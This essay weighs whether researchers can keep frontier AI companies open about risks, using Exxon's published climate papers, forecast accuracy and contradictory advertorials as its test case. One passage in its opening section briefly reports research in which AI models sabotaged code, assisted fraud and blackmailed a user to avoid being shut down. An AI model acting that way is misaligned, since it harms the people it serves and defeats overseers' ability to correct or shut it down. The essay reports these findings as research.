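# Exxon's published climate science and what it shows about openness at AI companies

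## The claim that staff will keep AI companies open, and Exxon as a test of it

Exxon was an American oil company, one of the largest in the world, which merged with its competitor Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. From the late 1970s it ran a research programme on carbon dioxide and climate, and from the early 1980s its scientists published their results in journals. Like most climate scientists, they expected that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. But from the end of the 1980s Exxon, Mobil and then the merged company told the public, through advertisements, speeches and the groups they funded, that the science was too uncertain to justify cutting fossil fuel use. Journalists, historians and lawyers have studied this record since 2015, mostly to establish what the company knew and whether it misled people.

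Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They often learn about the dangers of their systems before anyone else does, but they also earn money from those systems, which gives them a reason to keep bad news quiet. One hope, called staff-driven transparency here, is that a company's findings about risk will still become public because the researchers who made them want them known and can publish, speak or leave. Exxon is a useful test of this idea because its scientists published their climate research.

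### Why the staff might be enough

Few people can do frontier AI research, and companies compete hard for them. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributed the successes of employee campaigns to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet". The threat has worked at least once. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Belfield was writing about staff influence over what companies do, and the argument for staff-driven transparency extends his reasoning to what they disclose. An employer that buries a finding risks losing the people who made it, who will still know about it when they work elsewhere.

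Staff who leave usually go to a competitor. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki data published by Fortune (2026). Founders move too. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in the summer of 2026 and within days was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave in a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

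People like these take knowledge with them when they move, including knowledge that nobody has written down. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that firms gain technical know-how by hiring engineers from better-informed employers. New employers want know-how, but word of a danger may spread less easily. The evidence on this is anecdotal. The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former OpenAI employee's comment that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

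Researchers also expect to publish, and many employers let them. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the same author that staff there are "generally very free to publish things", though the effort of writing up puts some teams off. Developers commonly release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, its dangerous abilities and the misbehaviour that testers observed. These reports vary in quality. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 as lacking any substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model, and rates Meta's report on its Muse Spark model notably better. Some publications are still unflattering to the industry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's own research blog, described frontier models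 sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A year earlier, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had reported that models, including Anthropic's Claude, blackmailed a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. The 2026 update was written by people from four organisations, one of them a UK government institute, so no single employer could easily have buried its results.

To hide an alarming result, managers would need staff to keep quiet, even though those staff care about the result, have offers from competitors and have friends who work there. One leak would undo the effort, and the company would then have to answer both for the danger and for having hidden it. Even a manager with no interest in openness might therefore decide that hiding the result was too risky.

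There are good reasons to doubt the premises. Contracts can deter staff from speaking up. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes insiders' complaints in 2024 that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy had never barred such disclosures, and it published the policy some months later. It can still fire most of its staff at will, and those it fires can lose large future payouts. Hiring may also filter out the people the argument relies on. The essay *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* argues that a company can act against the wishes of everyone who works there, for instance by recruiting people who are reluctant to speak up or by keeping those who know about a risk apart from the rest. In the comments, an OpenAI researcher wrote that many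 people worried about human extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that safety-oriented researchers tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it. If that is right, staff who move freely between companies spread news of a danger, but the companies they leave lose the people most likely to look for the next one.

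### Four steps from a finding to an informed public

All of these doubts concern whether a finding gets out of the building. Suppose that it does. For a company's research to inform the public, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone at the company studies the risk.
2. The company or its staff publish the finding.
3. The finding reaches people who are not specialists, such as voters, legislators and customers.
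4. What the company says and pays for elsewhere does not outweigh the finding.

The public learns of a risk by this route only if four things happen: someone studies the risk, the finding is published, it reaches non-specialists, and it holds up against the company's other messages. The chance of this is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each p is the probability of one step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committed staff raise the first two probabilities to 0.95 each, while the third is 0.3 and the fourth is 0.5. The product is about 0.14. Making study and publication certain would raise it only to 0.15.

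The real values are unknown and surely differ by company and risk. The formula also leaves out the public's other sources, such as university scientists and regulators. But it does show the weak point in relying on staff to keep companies open. Researchers' scarce skills, easy movement between employers, friends at other companies and habit of publishing all influence whether a company studies a risk and publishes what it finds. Researchers seldom control the advertising budget, the lobbyists or the chief executive's speeches, though.

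Staff can go to the press themselves, and a few have. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, quit OpenAI in 2024 and said that its safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products, as TIME reported. A statement like that reaches people who will never open a technical paper. But Leike was judging the company's priorities, and readers could not learn from his statement what any particular test had found.

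### Exxon's record in outline

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's Management Committee that the most likely way humanity was influencing the climate was through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Two years later Exxon fitted out a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, and in 1980 it put together a team of climate modellers. Inside Climate News' *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago* reconstructs these years from internal papers and interviews.

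One of those papers resembles a present-day argument about AI. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who headed theoretical sciences at Exxon's research laboratories, reported that the company's modelling agreed with the scientific consensus on warming. He warned that publishing might draw press attention because of what Exxon sold, but he recommended it anyway, calling it an "ethical responsibility" to permit publication. Exxon followed his advice, and in 1983 and 1984 its researchers published at least three peer-reviewed papers, which independent specialists had checked before acceptance.

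Staff-driven transparency relies on people much like Cohen, who was senior and conscientious, and who argued successfully for openness even when it was inconvenient for the company. But according to Inside Climate News, he and Edward David, a former head of Exxon's research arm, later sided with Lee Raymond, the chief executive who campaigned against emission cuts, and published views contrary to mainstream climate science.

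Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and Exxon cut its staff deeply, including many who worked on climate. Climate then became a political subject. In 1989 Mobil began running climate advertorials in The New York Times. These were paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles, and most cast doubt on the science or on the case for acting. ExxonMobil continued them after the merger. Exxon had its own outlets in the 1990s, including Raymond's speeches and an industry coalition it had helped to found. Meanwhile, scientific opinion was growing firmer. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) dates the first conclusion by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, that warming was real to 1990, and its first conclusion that humans were causing it to 1995.

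The test is harder to interpret because, for most of the 1990s, Exxon's scientists wrote the papers while Mobil bought the advertisements. ExxonMobil has objected that critics conflate the two companies. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, reply that Exxon promoted doubt by other means before 1999, that Mobil supported mainstream climate research while it ran the advertisements, and that the merged company went on advertising doubt. The last point matters most here, because it means that in the early 2000s a single company was publishing climate science and buying newspaper space to question it, sometimes in the same year.

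Few people outside the field connected the papers with the advertisements until September 2015, when Inside Climate News published the first part of *Exxon The Road Not Taken* (2015). The nine-part series drew on eight months of work and on company documents going back to the late 1970s. *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings* (Breslow, 2015) reported the series' findings for PBS, the American public broadcaster, on the day of publication.

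ExxonMobil defended itself by saying that it had "continuously, publicly and openly" researched and discussed the risks of climate change, and it offered a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles as proof. Its critics Supran and Oreskes reviewed that list along with internal documents and advertisements. They concluded that the company had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it, but had misled the public. Edward Garvey, who worked on the tanker project, recalls that Exxon did not try to steer his team's research. His account appears in Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, an article on a 2023 analysis that found the company's forecasts highly accurate.

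Exxon's openness had limits even then. A 1982 primer on climate change circulated widely among its managers, but the environmental affairs office marked it as not for distribution outside the company. The primer stated that heading off warming would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", and Exxon's annual reports to securities regulators contained nothing so blunt. But the central scientific result, that rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet considerably, was in the journals. Exxon therefore passed the second step, publication, according to the company, its harshest academic critics and at least one of its former scientists. Any failure came later, in how far the findings spread and in what else the companies said and funded.

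### What a single case can refute

ExxonMobil's defence and the hopeful claim about AI developers both assume that a company whose scientists publish has been open with the public. Taken strictly, this means that whenever a company publishes what it knows about a risk, the public is safe from being misled by that company. A single genuine exception would disprove this, and Exxon and its successor are one if Supran and Oreskes's findings hold up.

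The Exxon case shows that p₃ × p₄, in the terms used above, is less than 1, but not how often publication fails. It is equally consistent with a value of 0.9 and a value of 0.1. Exxon was also not chosen at random from the companies that have published bad news about their products. Reporters and plaintiffs investigated it because its conduct seemed suspect. They would have found little to investigate at a company that published a warning, repeated it in its advertising and changed the product, and nobody has counted how many such companies there are. Estimating the usual outcome would require a sample of companies chosen without regard to what happened after they published.

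The Exxon record is also consistent with weaker versions of the claim. Publication may not prevent deception, but it may make deception harder to sustain or easier to prove afterwards. Exxon's published papers give this some support, because they helped Supran and Oreskes compare the company's science with its advertising. By then the first of those papers was more than thirty years old. A delay that long is very harmful even for a risk that develops over a century, and for a risk that might develop within a few years of a model's release, proof could come too late to be of any use.

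The refutation also depends on Exxon's scientists having published their real findings. If they had published vague or diluted results and kept the serious forecasts inside the company, Exxon would have failed at publication itself, and an advocate of staff-driven transparency could fairly reply that freer researchers would have done better. So it matters a good deal what the papers contained and how well their forecasts matched the warming that followed.

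## What Exxon's scientists published and how accurate it was

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming about as accurately as university and government researchers did, and their most accurate forecast appeared in a public US government report in 1985. The company did keep some things internal, chiefly its staff's estimates of when the warming would become noticeable and their franker judgements of how much harm it might do.

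### The papers and the people who wrote them

Supran and Oreskes counted 72 peer-reviewed documents by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists, published between 1982 and 2014. They took 69 from the company's own list and found three more themselves. The 72 include 53 academic journal articles, 13 government reports, four books or book chapters and two conference papers. Most of the documents that took a position accepted that humans were warming the planet. A company spokesman gave a larger total of nearly 150 papers, which includes work that was not peer-reviewed (Harvey, Clark and Storrow, 2023, *Exxon's own models predicted global warming. It ignored them*).

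Exxon recruited its climate modellers from universities. Brian Flannery, an associate professor of astronomy at Harvard who specialised in mathematical modelling, joined in 1980. Andrew Callegari, a mathematics professor at New York University, joined at about the same time and took over the company's carbon dioxide research in 1981. He then asked Martin Hoffert, a former NYU colleague, to consult for the team. Hoffert was already worried about carbon dioxide and accepted eagerly. He later described Flannery and Callegari as "very legitimate research guys", according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*.

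One of their early projects tested an argument for low warming, which an oil company might have preferred to leave unchallenged. Reginald Newell, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a co-author had argued that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by less than 1 °C, because most of the extra heat in the tropics would evaporate water instead of raising the temperature. The Exxon team put this mechanism into a simple climate model. It limited warming near the equator, but greater warming at the poles compensated, and the global average stayed within the range that most scientists expected, 1.5 to 4.5 °C per doubling. The team published the work in a journal in 1983. *CO2 driven equator-to-pole paleotemperatures* (Flannery, Callegari and colleagues, 1985) then compared the model's results for past climates with and without the evaporation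 effect.

The scientists needed permission to publish. The letter in which Roger Cohen reported these results to headquarters came with a timetable (Exxon, 1982). Hoffert would describe the model in general terms at a government-sponsored meeting that September, without the carbon dioxide calculations, which Flannery would present at a symposium in October. Journal manuscripts would follow if the company granted formal clearance. Exxon let the papers appear, but it could have withdrawn its permission.

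Haroon Kheshgi joined Exxon in 1986, after the layoffs, and became its principal climate scientist. He co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed documents. Those 52 make up 79% of the documents published after he was hired, which implies that only about six came out before he arrived. ExxonMobil's list of publications was titled "Haroon's CV" in its file metadata. One persistent researcher with good academic collaborators can evidently keep a company publishing for decades, so a long publication list is weak evidence that a company has many researchers working on a risk, or that they have any influence there.

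Kheshgi was also a contributing author of the chapter in the IPCC's 1995 report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". For the 2001 report he co-authored several chapters and the summary for policymakers, which attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to human activities. Flannery, who had published a good forecast, became the company's chief scientist and attended IPCC meetings from the outset. But by the early 1990s he was a prominent sceptic of the research he had once done. In a 1999 paper based on a speech to Exxon's European affiliates, he described the IPCC's 1995 wording as "recognizing that the jury is still out".

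### How the 1985 model worked

The forecast is in *Projecting the climatic effects of increasing carbon dioxide*, a public US Department of Energy report dated December 1985. Fifteen scientists wrote it, and Flannery was the only one from industry. He and Hoffert contributed a chapter on how quickly temperature would respond to rising carbon dioxide.

They used an energy balance model, which computes temperature from the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses. Theirs also included a simplified ocean. Hoffert, Callegari and a colleague had published the original version in 1980. The IPCC's *Time-Dependent Greenhouse Gas-Induced Climate Change*, a chapter of its 1990 assessment, sets out how a model of this type works:

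1. **Heat absorbed.** Extra carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to escape to space, so the Earth takes in more than it gives off. The size of this push, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is the forcing.
2. **Heat lost.** As the surface warms, it sends more heat back to space, in proportion to the warming. Once this extra loss equals the forcing, the temperature stops rising.
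3. **Heat stored.** Until then, the surplus goes into the ocean. A well-mixed top layer about 70 metres deep warms first, and heat spreads slowly downward from it. Cold water rises from below at about 4 metres a year, while water sinking near the poles carries some heat to the bottom, where it can stay for centuries.

In symbols, F = λT + N, where F is the forcing, T is the warming so far, λ is the extra heat lost to space for each degree of warming, and N is the heat going into the ocean. If N were zero, the planet would reach its final temperature at once. The larger N is, the further the warming so far falls short of the final warming.

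Hoffert and Flannery (1985) estimated the lag at 10 to 100 years in *Model projections of time-dependent response to increasing carbon dioxide*, a report published seven months before the chapter. Because of this lag, anyone who waits to see how much warming occurs will at first see only part of it. When the IPCC's calculations raised the forcing steadily for 70 years and then held it constant, only 40% of the remaining warming arrived in the following century, most of that in the first 20 years. The rest took many more centuries.

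A worked example gives a sense of the quantities. Climate scientists approximate the forcing from carbon dioxide as

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the concentration at the start, C is the concentration at the end and ln is the natural logarithm. From the early 1980s to 2019 carbon dioxide rose from roughly 340 to 410 parts per million (ppm). The forcing from that rise is 5.35 × ln(410/340), or about 1.0 watt per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide gives 3.7 watts.

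As an illustration, if doubling CO2 eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, the rise to 410 ppm would eventually cause 3 × 1.0/3.7, or about 0.8 °C, of warming. The ocean delays some of that. If 70% occurs while the concentration is rising, the warming over those four decades is a little under 0.6 °C. This calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of pollution particles, so it is not an estimate of what actually happened.

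The ocean also makes warming over a few decades easier to forecast. Scientists in the 1980s disagreed by a factor of three about the warming per doubling, from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which in the example gives an eventual warming of 0.4 to 1.2 °C. But in the IPCC's runs, a less sensitive climate approached its eventual warming faster. During a steady rise in forcing, the temperature climbed at about 85% of the eventual rate when the assumed warming per doubling was 1.5 °C, and at 63% when it was 4.5 °C. These percentages give a warming of about 0.3 to 0.8 °C over the four decades, a range of a little more than a factor of two. So a simple model could do fairly well over a few decades even though nobody knew how much the planet would eventually warm.

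In their report, Hoffert and Flannery projected warming of about 1 °C by 2000 relative to 1850, and a further 2 to 5 °C over the next century. They cautioned that nobody had sufficiently explored how much uncertainties might change these predictions, and that modellers had no clear strategy for testing their models against observations. The figure for 2000 was somewhat too high. Inside Climate News put the actual rise at about 0.8 °C in 2015.

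Exxon's modellers were working in the mainstream of the field. Cess and Goldenberg, at a public university in New York, had already used a 70-metre mixed layer with heat spreading down from it in *The Effect of Ocean Heat Capacity Upon Global Warming* (1981). When the IPCC projected the coming century's warming in 1990, it used the ocean and climate model that Hoffert had developed with Callegari and their colleague, as Hoffert told the Department of Energy in *The Role of Clouds and Oceans in Global Greenhouse Warming* (1992). Agreement between Exxon's forecasts and academic ones is therefore less impressive than it looks, since some of the models were closely related.

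### How the forecasts compared with the warming

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes in *Science* in January 2023, was the first systematic check of an oil company's climate forecasts. The idea came from a tweet. Stefan Rahmstorf, a German climate scientist, had laid observed temperatures over a graph of the company's projections from Supran and Oreskes's earlier work and found a startlingly close match.

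Supran and colleagues avoided selecting only accurate projections by searching all 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications they had collected, and keeping every one that gave both a future temperature path and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. That left 12 documents with 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the average of five temperature records, from the year of the document to 2019 or the projection's last year, whichever came first.

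They compared the projections with observations by warming per decade and by warming relative to forcing. The second measure avoids penalising a good climate model because its users guessed wrongly about future emissions. A projection passed if its difference from the observations could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainty in both (a 95% confidence interval). The share that passed depends on which measure is used and on whether scenarios drawn in the same graph count separately.

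| What counts as one projection | Passed on warming per decade | Passed on warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Each scenario | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Each graph or table | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

These are the 63% to 83% in the study's headline finding. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, while 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 ± 0.03 °C. Two of the 18 are also among Exxon's 16, but removing them made almost no difference.

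The pass rate is an awkward measure because vaguer forecasts pass more easily. The two graphs or tables that failed on warming per decade both lacked error bars. A 1982 Exxon forecast narrowly failed although it was closer to the observations than several that passed.

Skill scores avoid this problem by comparing a forecast's error with the error of guessing that the temperature would not change. A forecast with a third of that guess's error scores about 67%, which was the average for all 16 projections, both for warming per decade and for warming relative to forcing. The company's own models did a little better, scoring 72% and 75% respectively, while the academic and government projections averaged 69% on both. A guess of no change is easy to beat when the planet is warming, since any forecast trend above zero and below twice the real one will beat it. Exxon's typical forecast was therefore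 good but not remarkably accurate, with an error of roughly a third of the warming that occurred.

The highest score, 99%, went to the central projection in Hoffert and Flannery's 1985 chapter, partly because its carbon dioxide path turned out to be about right. Their projections for two other emissions scenarios scored 28% and 64%. The projections that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988, also for three scenarios, scored between 38% and 66%. Harvard Magazine's *Documenting Climate Change Deception* concludes that Exxon's projections were better than Hansen's, but it compares his full range with only the 99%.

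The comparison is fairer when warming is measured relative to forcing, which removes the effect of the emissions guesses. Hoffert and Flannery's three projections still did better overall on this measure, scoring between 77% and 92%, while Hansen's scored between 28% and 81%.

Other scores rest on little data. A projection from 1997 ran only to 2010, and over 13 years natural ups and downs can hide or exaggerate the trend. It scored 93% on warming per decade but 34% relative to forcing, where the plausible range ran from −43% to 80%. The 12 in-house projections also amount to a test of only about three models. Seven came from the 1985 energy balance model, four came from a later model that Kheshgi and academic colleagues used, and the last was a forecast by Exxon's corporate planners. The models were all simple and gave a global average, so they could not have been much use for predicting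 local conditions.

Supran and Oreskes are also critics of the company. A grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund supported Supran's work on the study. Oreskes was once a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that represents plaintiffs suing Exxon. The firm says it paid her for 3.5 hours of work in 2017. ExxonMobil has accused her of failing to disclose a conflict of interest. Such funding and sympathies could well influence which company a researcher studies and how harshly the paper describes it. They are less likely to have changed the scores, since the study's data and code are public and others can check them.

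In its reply to Harvey and colleagues, ExxonMobil did not dispute the numbers. Its spokesman said that the company's understanding of climate science had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", and that people who say Exxon knew are wrong in their conclusions. The first claim is close to what Supran and colleagues found. If Exxon only kept pace with the field, its forecasts were still as good as anyone's, and whether its scientists were ahead doesn't matter for a test of staff-driven transparency.

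### Which findings were public

Exxon's published projections scored higher on average than its internal ones, so the scores don't suggest that it kept the better ones to itself. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed publications and seven were internal, and each group contained eight of the 16 projections. For warming per decade, the individual scores that Supran and colleagues report average 74% for the public projections and about 60% for the internal ones. Much of that gap comes from one projection that James Black showed to managers in 1977, which forecast far too much warming and scored worse than a guess of no change. Without it, the internal average is 71%. For warming relative to forcing, the public projections average 79%, and the internal ones average 70% even without Black's.

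Most of the public projections came later than the internal ones, when more science was available. But the two can be compared directly in 1985, because Flannery gave an internal presentation that year using the same model as the public chapter. His four internal projections scored between 46% and 87% on warming per decade, and the chapter's central projection scored higher than all four.

Exxon's managers saw forecasts before the public saw any from Exxon. The internal documents with projections begin in 1977, and the first publication among the 12 is the 1985 chapter. Much of the early internal material was already public knowledge, though. One graph in Black's briefing, which showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years, came from an article that the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. had published four months earlier. But outsiders could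 not see that Exxon's own scientists were telling its management to take such work seriously.

The corporate planners' 1982 forecast, which scored 82% and assumed high growth in emissions, appeared in the primer that Exxon restricted to its own staff. Exxon's predictions of when human-caused warming would become detectable were also largely internal. Supran and colleagues found them in ten internal reports and one peer-reviewed publication from 1979 to 1985, with a middle estimate of 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC's 1995 conclusion fell just inside that range. Scientists at the time commonly expected a date around 2000, judging by Cohen's 1982 letter, which described it as what was "generally believed".

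Readers could learn some findings only by calculating them. Five company studies from 1982 to 2005, three of them peer-reviewed, contained enough information to work out how much carbon humanity could still emit while keeping warming below 2 °C or carbon dioxide below 550 ppm. Supran and Oreskes derived budgets of 251 to 716 billion tonnes for the years 2015 to 2100, compared with 442 to 651 billion in more recent research. A 2003 paper by Kheshgi and a co-author listed carbon budgets outright, but for the 1982 primer, Supran and Oreskes had to interpolate in a table and subtract the emissions up to 2015.

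Steve Knisely, a summer intern at Exxon, had put the same idea far more plainly in a 1979 report that circulated within the company. He concluded that the industry might have to leave 80% of its recoverable fossil fuel reserves in the ground to avoid a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Exxon's scientists also discussed harm most frankly in internal documents. In 1981 a colleague of Cohen's wrote in an analysis for a senior vice president that the effects of warming would be "well short of catastrophic" in the early years. Cohen replied that this might be too reassuring, because it was "distinctly possible" that the warming after 2030 would be catastrophic, at least for a substantial fraction of the world's population. The peer-reviewed papers dealt mostly with methods and with ways to limit warming. Only ten of the 72 discussed its effects, though a few of those were blunt, including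 a 2002 paper in which Hoffert and co-authors warned of dying coral reefs and of rising seas as the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up.

The public missed something when Cohen's warning of catastrophe stayed inside Exxon, because a senior scientist's warning is much harder to ignore than a temperature curve. But the published forecasts were specific and undiluted, and anyone who read the 1985 chapter could learn how fast Exxon's scientists expected the world to warm.

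## Exxon's papers, memos and advertisements compared

Scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, mostly accepted in their papers that humans were warming the planet, while Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, mostly told newspaper readers that this was in doubt. The difference is large and has held up against most of the company's objections. The clearest evidence that one company contradicted its own published science comes from the five years after Exxon and Mobil merged at the end of 1999.

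### How Supran and Oreskes sorted the documents

The main evidence is a content analysis, in which researchers sort documents by fixed rules and then compare groups of them by counting. For their 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes gathered 187 documents dated 1977 to 2014. These were the 72 peer-reviewed publications and 32 internal documents already described, 36 advertorials from The New York Times, and 47 other publications that were not peer-reviewed, such as speeches, conference papers and company pamphlets.

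They coded each document on three questions: whether it acknowledged or doubted that warming was real and human-caused, whether it acknowledged or doubted that warming would do harm, and whether it doubted that the problem could be solved at a reasonable cost. A document could also take no position, or mix acknowledgement with doubt. It could count as acknowledging human-caused warming without saying so outright. For example, a paper on storing carbon dioxide in the ocean would count if it assumed that the gas causes warming.

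Scientific opinion changed so much over these decades that doubt that was sensible in 1982 could be misleading in 2002. Supran and Oreskes therefore applied a reasonable doubt filter. It excuses doubt that warming is real in documents up to 1990 and doubt that humans are causing it in documents up to 1995, the years when the IPCC first reached those conclusions. So a 1982 memo that predicted warming but noted that nobody had yet detected it counts simply as acknowledging.

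One of the two authors coded all 187 documents. As a check, both independently coded a random 36 of them, and they agreed on the overall position about the cause of warming 89% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so they also reported Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 0 is random coding and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders scored 0.85 on cause and 0.77 on harm. A score of 0.85 means they disagreed about 15% as often as chance would predict.

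### What the counts show

In the columns on cause and harm below, the second number is how many documents took any position on that question.

| Documents | Total | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Acknowledged harm | Doubted that it could be solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 39 of 47 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 72 |
| Internal documents | 32 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 32 |
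| Publications without peer review | 47 | 23 of 35 | 10 of 22 | 9 of 47 |
| Advertorials | 36 | 3 of 26 | 3 of 21 | 23 of 36 |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on the cause of climate change, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt and two mixed doubt with acknowledgement. Of the 47 papers, one expressed doubt that remained after the filter was applied, two expressed doubt that was filtered out, and five were mixed.

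Supran and Oreskes calculated that a gap this wide between papers and advertorials would arise by chance about four times in ten trillion if a document's position had nothing to do with its type. That overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats each document as independent evidence, and Haroon Kheshgi co-wrote most of the papers. But the difference between 39 of 47 papers and 3 of 26 advertorials is convincing even without a statistical test.

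The evidence on harm is weaker. The study describes the differences between the four groups as significant, but differences that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The difference between papers and advertorials alone is just below that threshold, at 4.5%. Whether warming can be solved is partly a judgement about costs, and a company could sincerely disagree with its scientists about that. Mobil warned in 1997 that binding emissions targets would bring high fuel bills and factory closures. This prediction was self-interested, but it did not contradict Exxon's climate models.

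None of the advertorials mentioned the possibility that limits on emissions would leave some fossil fuels unusable, though twenty-four of the documents alluded to it. This omission is harder to excuse, since that possibility would matter a great deal to an oil company's investors.

Without the filter, the number of internal documents that simply acknowledged human-caused warming falls from 16 to 3. Of the 18 documents then counted as taking a position, 11 were mixed and 4 expressed only doubt.

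The unfiltered result better reflects the memos. A 1979 Exxon study reported the most widely held theory, that burning fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but also noted great uncertainty in the climate models. The 1982 primer gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and said there was not yet unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming. These statements were reasonable at the time, and they don't support the popular picture of a company that was privately certain while it expressed doubt in public.

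The dates also weaken that picture. All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, and the first of the 36 advertorials appeared in 1989. Only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position fall in the period of the advertorials. The collection consists mostly of papers that journalists obtained or that the company released in its own defence, so it is not a random sample of Exxon's files. The internal documents are therefore weak evidence of what managers believed in private while the advertisements were running. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison because they kept coming out throughout those years.

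### What the papers left unsaid

Of the company's 72 papers, 47 took a position on the cause of warming, and 83% of those acknowledged without reservation that humans were causing it. The other 25 papers did not address the cause, so only 54% of all 72 acknowledged human-caused warming without reservation.

Even then, readers might not notice the acceptance. One of Supran and Oreskes's examples of a milder acknowledgement is a 1995 paper on making the oceans more alkaline so that they would store more carbon dioxide. The paper described this as one technique for limiting climate change. A specialist would understand that the problem was taken for granted, but other readers would not see the paper as a warning from an oil company.

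Exxon's papers contained much less about harm. Ten discussed the effects of warming, and three of those expressed only doubt. One, from 2000, argued that science could not yet give reliable guidance on what level of greenhouse gases, if any, would be dangerous. Exxon's journal articles therefore offered very little to contradict Mobil's 1995 advertorial "The sky is not falling", although scientists outside the company had published plenty about the likely harm.

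Content analysis can easily miss a failure in the choice of research questions. A company can publish dozens of sound papers, none of them embarrassing to it, simply because its scientists work on questions that don't lead to embarrassing answers. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil’s climate change communications*, found that the technical fixes in the papers centred on approaches compatible with continued fossil fuel use, such as capturing carbon dioxide and injecting it into the ocean. Nothing in the record analysed here establishes that managers steered the research that way, and scientists at an oil company might well have chosen those subjects themselves.

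### Advertisements beside papers of the same years

In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate binding emissions limits in Kyoto, Mobil ran nine advertorials that cast doubt on human-caused warming. In one, it said that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet". In another, it called for research to reach a consensus view, although the IPCC had published one two years earlier. By contrast, Exxon's scientists discussed in a peer-reviewed 1998 paper how long carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would continue to influence the climate, and suggested that the effect might matter on the timescale of ice ages.

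In 2000, after the merger, ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. It included a graph of past sea-surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic, and stressed natural variation in the climate. Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution had reconstructed those temperatures for an article in *Science*. He called the company's use of them "very misleading" because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet, and said that treating it as if it did was "something no responsible scientist would do". By contrast, the conclusion of Hoffert and Flannery's 1985 chapter had the heading "Consensus CO2 Warming".

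The same year, ExxonMobil attacked a draft US government assessment of how climate change would affect the country. In an advertorial titled "Political cart before a scientific horse", the company described the climate models behind the assessment as unreliable and said that most of the underlying reports were not yet open to scientific review. Supran and Oreskes called the claim about review untrue in their 2020 addendum. Michael MacCracken, who had directed the office coordinating the assessment, wrote to ExxonMobil's chief executive in 2002 that calling the company's position out of the mainstream was "a gross understatement". MacCracken had also co-edited the 1985 government report that contained Exxon's best forecast.

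The papers and advertisements from 2004 are the most useful to compare, because Exxon and Mobil had merged by then. That year Kheshgi published a paper on how long the ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which referred to the share of human emissions that stays in the air and helps to warm the climate. Another of his papers that year gave the cumulative emissions that would keep carbon dioxide to 550 parts per million. In an advertorial the same year, ExxonMobil stressed the "debate over climate change" and argued that scientific uncertainties limited any "objective, quantitative determinations regarding the human role in recent climate change".

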